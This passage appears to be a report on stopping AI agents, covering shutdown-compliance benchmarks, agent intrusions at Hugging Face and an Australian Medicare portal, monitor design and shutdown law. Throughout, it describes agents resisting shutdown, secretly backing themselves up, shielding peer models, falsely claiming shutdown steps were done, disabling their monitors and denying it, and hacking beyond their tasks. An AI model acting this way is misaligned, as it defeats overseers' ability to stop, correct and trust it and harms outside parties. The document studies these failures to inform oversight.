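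Other companies' newer models still fail in some simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully if its operator ordered a shutdown. When the order came, the model's reasoning began, "First, I need to back myself up." It copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it deleted the public appeal but secretly made another copy elsewhere. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 discovered that its user was defrauding investors. He told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so these cases show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

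### Interrupting recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test shutdown without inventing a story for each test. Testers cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through and insert a stop request. The model under test receives everything up to the cut as if it had done the work itself, and then has to respond. Testers can use any recording, so they can keep switching to material that no model has seen in training.

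They used 50 recordings from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench 2 contains difficult command-line tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains sessions in which developers worked with coding agents and sometimes interrupted them. In one session, a developer asked an agent to update a help file. The agent began installing software instead, so the developer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

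Seven models each faced six kinds of stop request at ten points in each recording, which makes 63,000 tests. The requests were:

- a plain instruction to stop;
- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
- a production outage that needs the agent's computing resources;
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler;
- a notice that the team had cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and must stop.

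An agent told to shut down has a legitimate reason to hesitate, because anyone might have written the message. Biyani and colleagues therefore signed every shutdown request with a secret key and gave the agent a fingerprint of that key in advance. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the harness to check the signature before deciding. They counted a reply as non-compliant if the agent postponed, refused or went on issuing commands for its task.

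Overall, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives the rates for each model and the results of two further tests in which the agent could not check signatures.

| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | Terminal-Bench, no signatures | Forged requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
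| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

How often a model complies with stop requests in one setting is a poor guide to how often it will in another. Qwen, an open-weight model, failed to comply about 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. Its failure rate also varied with the kind of request, reaching 27% on Terminal-Bench when the reason for stopping was a production outage.

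In roughly 300 of the tests, the agent asked for a signature check, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop, so doubt about who sent the request can't explain its reply. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

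A second model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and the agent had used the signature check in few of them. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant replies on each dataset, the agent put the task ahead of the order. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in over half of the non-compliant replies. Some agents apparently took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

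On all three datasets, agents complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task. This fits the unfinished-work explanation, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, but the six requests differ in several other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at most. The timing of the request had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, agents were more likely to carry on when asked to stop late in a task. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 22% near the beginning to 3% near the end, largely because it found fewer of the requests suspicious.

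Some of the failures look like mistakes. In 19% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that had a usable label, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. The share was 46% among such replies to the plain instruction to stop. Qwen did worst on this instruction in the SWE-chat sessions, at 18%, so much of its apparent defiance there may have come from choosing the wrong command.

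In other respects, the headline rates make agents look too compliant. Biyani and colleagues don't count empty or garbled replies as non-compliance in the signed tests. Only 90.3% of the replies on Terminal-Bench registered a stop, so the system would have been left running almost 10% of the time. The tests also cover only how an agent responds after it receives a stop request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score.

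### Requests that nobody can verify

Before the signed tests, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text, with no signatures and no trusted operator. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 23.0%, compared with 11.7% and 0% in the signed tests. In about three-quarters of the failures across both benchmarks, the agent kept working without postponing or refusing the request.

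Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the unsigned tests count every reply that isn't a stop as a failure. If we apply that rule to both versions, Fable 5 fails 6% of the time with signatures and 23% without them, Qwen 26% and 48%, and Kimi 6% and 29%. DeepSeek fails more often with signatures (29%) than without them (7%), perhaps because the extra commands gave it more ways to answer in the wrong format. Signatures still appear to help most models, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

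The researchers then hid the overseer's emergency halt in material that an agent reads as it works, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results. Nobody in charge had issued these requests, so the agent should have ignored them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, and Grok 4.6 stopped for 15.

Stopping for every message that says to stop is a failure, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent could then halt it. A burglar could halt a security agent with a line in a log file, and a competitor could halt a company's purchasing agent with a note in an invoice. Operators may also disable the off-switch if false stops happen too often.

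Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents have no way to check stop requests, those that ignore fewer real ones obey more forged ones. Their averages support this, since Gemini was among the most obedient models and the easiest to fool. But the forgeries all used the overseer's wording, and the trade-off looks much milder if we compare them only with real, unsigned requests in the same words. Fable 5 stopped for 48 of 50 of these real requests when they appeared in its terminal output, and for one of the 32 forgeries. DeepSeek and Kimi stopped for all of the real requests and five of the forgeries. These models were evidently using something about where the message appeared. The samples are small, and a cleverer forgery might imitate those clues.

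A signature is a better defence against forged stop requests, but only if the agent checks it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol checked the signature on only 7% of signed requests, yet it stopped for nearly all of the requests. That is convenient for an operator, but an agent that stops without checking the signature would presumably stop for a forged request too.

### Decisions that an agent makes about itself

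Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates with a different test. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person raises a problem, the agent learns that the solution would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, and the person then leaves the decision to the agent. They counted self-preservation whenever the agent prevented, delayed or reversed that outcome, or hesitated before complying. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, self-preservation occurred 26.4% of the time, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

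Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every signed request in ShutdownMod. The two results are compatible, because obeying an order to shut down is different from volunteering to shut down when nobody insists. Companies that leave agents to manage their own access and replacements will depend on the agents volunteering, and a high obedience score is weak evidence that they will.

The total includes some reasonable conduct. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a self-preservation rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many operators would welcome. Still, in 70% of all self-preservation cases the necessary step never happened. In 35% of the cases the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken it already, so an operator who read only the agent's replies would think the shutdown was going ahead.

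Changing what the agent stood to lose had the largest effect. Self-preservation blocked the outcome 24% of the time when the agent faced permanent deletion, but 12% when it faced a restricted mode instead. This is some evidence that these agents act partly out of concern for themselves, or an imitation of it. Other comparisons suggest that they also resist to protect the work. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted 10% of the time. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, which many people would also hesitate to delete, it resisted 54% of the time.

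### Models that protect other models

Sometimes the operator asks one agent to shut down another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues found agents protecting the peers they were supposed to switch off. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists the methods agents have used: inflating the peer's evaluation scores, tampering with the shutdown mechanism and copying the peer's weights elsewhere, often without any explicit incentive.

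Zhang and colleagues included cases in which the other agent was an assistant of the first, another instance of the same model, or the agent deciding whether to keep it. When an agent protected one of these agents, it took direct action in 70% of cases, for example by cancelling the shutdown. Some of this apparent loyalty may be reluctance to delete anything useful. In one comparison, agents obstructed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary software tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

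A model can also protect another model from correction without interfering with a shutdown. Lynch and colleagues had models label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said the "non-compliant" label would be used to train the refusal out of future models, compared with 16.7% when the other label had that consequence. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. A stricter definition of the labels cut the 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors.

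Companies already use models to monitor other models. If a monitor sometimes sides with the agent it is watching, it will tend to fail when the agent does.

### Stop commands to deployed agents

Evidence from ordinary use is more anecdotal. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public complaints about three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, Gemini CLI began making edits its user hadn't asked for, and the user typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that reverted the files without checking for unsaved work. It had probably interpreted the order as a request to undo its edits.

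In other cases the fault was in the software around the model. A Codex user stopped the program while it was stuck condensing a long conversation, but the next message restarted the condensing. Another user limited an hourly schedule to 17 runs but found 116 in the logs. People tried to intervene in at least 22 of the 30 incidents. They fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. Yan chose the incidents because they were well documented and something had gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often stop commands fail in general.

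These agents kept going because they misread an order, or because a stop button ended the current step without removing what had caused it. None of them tried to survive. These problems are easier to fix than a goal of staying on, and for now operators are probably more likely to encounter them.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves outside tests. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. The model may just have been more likely to call the situation real when it had already decided to act. Lynch and colleagues report stronger evidence from a later experiment, in which suppressing the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail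 rate from 0% to about 7%.

Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Google DeepMind found that in 89% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a shutdown warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge, as if the puzzle were to get around it. In *SurvAIval*, telling the agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. So we can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to every score.

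Tests built from real recordings are harder to recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, while the SWE-chat ones scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts from actual use. These estimates don't establish what the tested models noticed, but they are a reason to give the SWE-chat results more weight. The SWE-chat tests also had the highest proportion of agents that carried on after confirming that the request was genuine.

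### What a 1% failure rate amounts to

Suppose a company's coding agents handle ten million sessions a day, and somebody orders the agent to stop in one session out of a hundred. If 1% of those orders fail, 1,000 agents a day carry on. Most of these failures would be harmless, because the person would close the program or ask again. Asking again helps less if the agent still has the same unfinished task or suspicion it had the first time.

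The same rate is much more serious when an operator has to stop many agents at once. In July 2026, 700 OpenAI agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of ignoring an order to stop, about seven would be expected to carry on, and the chance that all of them stopped would be less than 0.1% (0.99⁷⁰⁰). Even at a failure rate of 0.1% per agent, the chance that all of them stopped would be only about 50%. But agents that share weights tend to fail together, so it is more likely that either nearly all of them would stop or a large group would carry on.

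A perfect test score doesn't show that a model will always stop, either. Four models had no failures in about 3,000 SWE-chat tests each, but all of those tests came from the same 50 sessions. If something about certain sessions makes an agent ignore orders, as many as 6% of sessions could be like that even though none of these 50 were.

Operating systems have long stopped programs in two steps. They first send a request, which gives the program a chance to save its work, and if it is still running after a short wait, they end it by force. An operator can do the same with an agent, first sending a message so that it can stop in an orderly way, then using a switch outside the agent to make sure it stops if the message fails. The failure rates above then measure how often the operator will need the switch. Before using it, someone, or some program, has to notice that the message didn't work.

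## Noticing that something is wrong and deciding to stop

Before anyone can order a stop, someone has to detect unusual activity, trace it to a particular system, judge how serious it is and reach a person with the authority to act. After the order, someone has to check that the system has stopped. In 2026 OpenAI had trouble with each of these steps, and it has published detailed accounts of much of what happened.

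### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and some forbidden internet access |
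| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face until its security team cuts them off |
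| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents at work inside OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which staff had missed |

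The 27 June alert came two weeks before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The on-call staff traced it correctly but misjudged how serious it was, possibly because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

On 5 July the security team found what looked like a compromised server, and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response didn't realise that agents had been using the server to send each other messages, although another team had seen them do so in late May. The tests therefore restarted with the underlying problem unsolved, and the agents were back online within about a day.

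Hugging Face did not know who owned the agents that had broken into its systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, their last action there was on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and OpenAI's server name had turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation. OpenAI identified the agents as its own a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, and might have taken longer if they had not also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure.

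Both sides needed AI to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and advises other defenders to have one ready. Outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI and found about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and over 70,000 messages and files, according to Semafor, and they relied on AI to read them.

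OpenAI also had difficulty confirming that its halt was complete. The version of the model that it found on 29 July had been handling little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left behind. Counting the programs that have ended would not reveal such keys, so someone also has to look for credentials, accounts and files that could help a later agent continue an earlier one's work.

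### The Medicare portal

By the time OpenAI noticed that its agent had breached an Australian government website, there was apparently nothing left to stop. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time, based on documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent researching medical spending without the safeguards of a public model broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs.

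On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff began dealing with the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The prime minister told the public on 24 September, adding that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

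The announcement came 97 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more before it sent the email. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but OpenAI knew about the breach during the second, so only a faster decision to tell someone, or a legal deadline, would have shortened it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed two more incidents that it rated "critical" and had discovered only months after they happened.

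A company may stop its agents without telling anyone. Fortune (2026) reports researchers' findings that OpenAI agents filled a German wiki with messages to one another. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity ended abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, and the researchers concluded that its staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. If so, the shutdown worked, but the moderators never learned what they had been dealing with, and OpenAI's leaders may have missed a warning they could have used in July.

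### Agents that weakened their monitoring

A monitor is useful only while it is running. On 3 October 2026 an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring turned off.

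OpenAI couldn't determine whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Excess zeal is a plausible explanation in the first case, since an alert might well count as a message. The agent's false denial in the second case is more troubling. Whatever the agent's motive, a programmer who believed it would have thought the monitor was still there.

Operators should treat silence from a monitor as an alarm. If each monitor regularly sends a signal to a separate system that the agent can't edit, that system can pause the agent when the signal stops.

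Even a monitor that stays on may detect less than it used to. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

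### An hour is a long time

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions, or about 160 an hour. Most of them fell on a single day, so the agents averaged at least 360 an hour that day. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of servers. If a committee had waited until the next morning to discuss the incident, it would have become much bigger by the time they met.

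The agents' own decisions took minutes. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed outside its task. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone had authorised it.

OpenAI's new procedure for its research is quicker than a committee. When a chain-of-thought monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If each stage takes its full half-hour, an agent working at the Hugging Face pace takes about 160 more actions, or over 360 at the busiest rate. A pause at that point would still have prevented most of the damage in July, but it may come too late for faster agents.

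These monitors weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely. Even with an earlier page, people would still have faced the same decision they got wrong on 27 June.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

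An automatic trigger acts without waiting for a person, but it also acts on the monitor's mistakes. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions, it raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. Because more than 99% of the alarms will be false, these reviewers are likely to get used to dismissing them.

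If the monitor pauses each flagged session automatically, nobody has to react quickly. This is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous session matters more than interrupting about 110 harmless ones, which seems likely when an interruption delays a programmer by only a few minutes. But if each alarm shut down the model for every customer, the same monitor would cause about 1,000 needless outages a day. Shutting down only when two monitors flag the same session would cut the false alarms to about one a day, if their errors were independent, but the pair would catch only about eight of the ten dangerous sessions. Even one needless outage a day is too many for a commercial service. It therefore makes sense to automate narrow pauses and have a person decide on broad shutdowns, with automatic action if that person doesn't answer.

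OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically when the people it pages don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It also offers customers a monitor that can stop a conversation. The product's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor reviews actions while the agent works instead of approving each one first, so a stop may come after the harm. OpenAI tells customers that when the system reports a paused request, it has only registered a block. They still have to check whether the agent stopped and what it had already done.

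Some triggers don't depend on judging an agent's intentions. The July test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. A limit on the time spent on any one problem might have ended many of these runs early, but the test would then have underestimated the models' abilities, which it was meant to measure.

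### What to have in place beforehand

OpenAI had an incident response plan before July. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among the risks it covers and includes procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical incidents. After the breach, OpenAI began adding rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, a list of the teams that must take part, and a clear statement of who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, all of which the July response had lacked. It is also building a tool that finds and halts every test of a given type across the company. In September it introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

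The person named to make the decision needs a deputy, because agents work through nights and weekends. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, ran over a weekend. The contact list should also include people outside the company. Emailing a public inbox was a slow way to reach the Australian government, and in July OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that the other needed.

Thresholds are most useful if people agree on them before an incident, when nobody yet has a favourite project at stake. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new 30-minute rule they would need a reason to let it continue. But the rule could still fail in the same way, because a responder who traced an accurate alert like that day's to a known test might call it a false alarm. A written threshold could prevent this by requiring a pause for certain behaviour, such as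 unauthorised internet access, whatever test it came from.

Drills can test how staff respond as well as whether the switch works. An organisation could send its on-call staff an alert with an innocent-looking explanation, like the one in June, and time how long they take to trace it, reach the decision maker and confirm that every instance has stopped. It could also leave one little-used copy running to see whether anyone finds it.

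The person who orders a stop also needs protection. If they halt a profitable system and the alarm proves false, everyone can see the cost and who gave the order. If they let it run, usually nothing happens, and when something does, many other people will have missed it too. Some pilots continue unstable landings despite clear instructions to break off, so instructions alone may not be enough. Managers could promise in writing that nobody will suffer for a pause that followed the rules, keep the cost of pauses out of the responder's budget and performance review, and count a false alarm that staff handled correctly as a successful drill.

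## Who may order a shutdown

A company can halt its own AI system without anyone's permission. The law matters when the company won't act, or when people outside it think the danger is greater than the company does. In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models, using export controls not written with chatbots in mind. The European Union has powers designed for AI. Proposals in Congress and California for a dedicated shutdown power have not yet become law.

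### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official as saying that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign staff. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models for all users.

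The letter was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. To reach foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to their home country.

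Answering a prompt probably doesn't release any technology. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought existing controls didn't cover it. Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access does give away some of the technology. But the regulation that the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied to every foreign national.

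The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the bypass to making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company later asked eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, to write the exploit code, and all eight did. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government had given it only verbal evidence by the evening of the order and didn't explain in the letter what military use the models made possible, so outsiders had little evidence for checking the government's case.

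Anthropic estimated that it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. These users had no time to prepare. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that the withdrawal hurt people who defend computer systems, contrary to its purpose, and angered Europeans. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

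On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to share what it learns about ways around their safeguards.

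The export power worked quickly because Anthropic complied before disputing the order. But the power restricts who may use a model, not whether the model runs. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer that could might have kept serving Americans, and a team of US citizens could have kept the model running internally. The power is therefore poorly suited to stopping a rogue agent. Officials can also ask a company to restrict a model without ordering it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might hesitate to refuse such a request.

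### Courts, electricity and European law

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut off the electricity to stop an AI system, even if they agreed that it had escaped. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a night-shift engineer overseeing it should have the permissions to stop it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone them to December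 2027. The Act mostly classifies systems by use, so an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, so the process is more like a product recall than an emergency stop. The provider could also keep running the model for customers outside the EU, or for itself. Because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, a company could argue that Article 93 doesn't cover an incident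 like the breach of Hugging Face.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the US government order a company to stop a running model because of something the model had done. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu's office has published a draft, dated 13 July, with the details.

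The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operated such a system, offered it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud company that resells another developer's model might therefore have to comply too. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

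DHS would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to consider requiring gentler measures as well, for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. These could include slowing the system, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to take into account the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

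The government's power to issue orders depends on a "covered incident", which must happen outside red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws) or other structured testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
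- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions, subverting a monitor or gaining access to its own weights.

A case does not require actual harm unless it rests on deaths or economic damage. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October 2026 would probably count if it ran on a model that OpenAI sells. Read literally, the definition of loss of control might also cover a coding agent that reorganises the wrong folder, so much would depend on the department's judgement.

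A company would have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident had occurred and order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This outside check could catch mistakes such as the one in July, when OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the model during their own shutdown.

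The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company that had done nothing wrong could be bound by it for a week before getting a decision. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

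The draft doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the off-switch, although refinery engineers wouldn't trust an untested shutdown valve. It also exempts violations caused by a technical defect, provided the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it a few weeks later. DHS might be able to require regular tests in its rules, but the exemption for defects is in the bill itself.

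### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill probably wouldn't have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal hacking test, and the bill excludes structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill also covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model. The draft is dated 13 July, when not even OpenAI knew about the attack, which may explain the poor fit.

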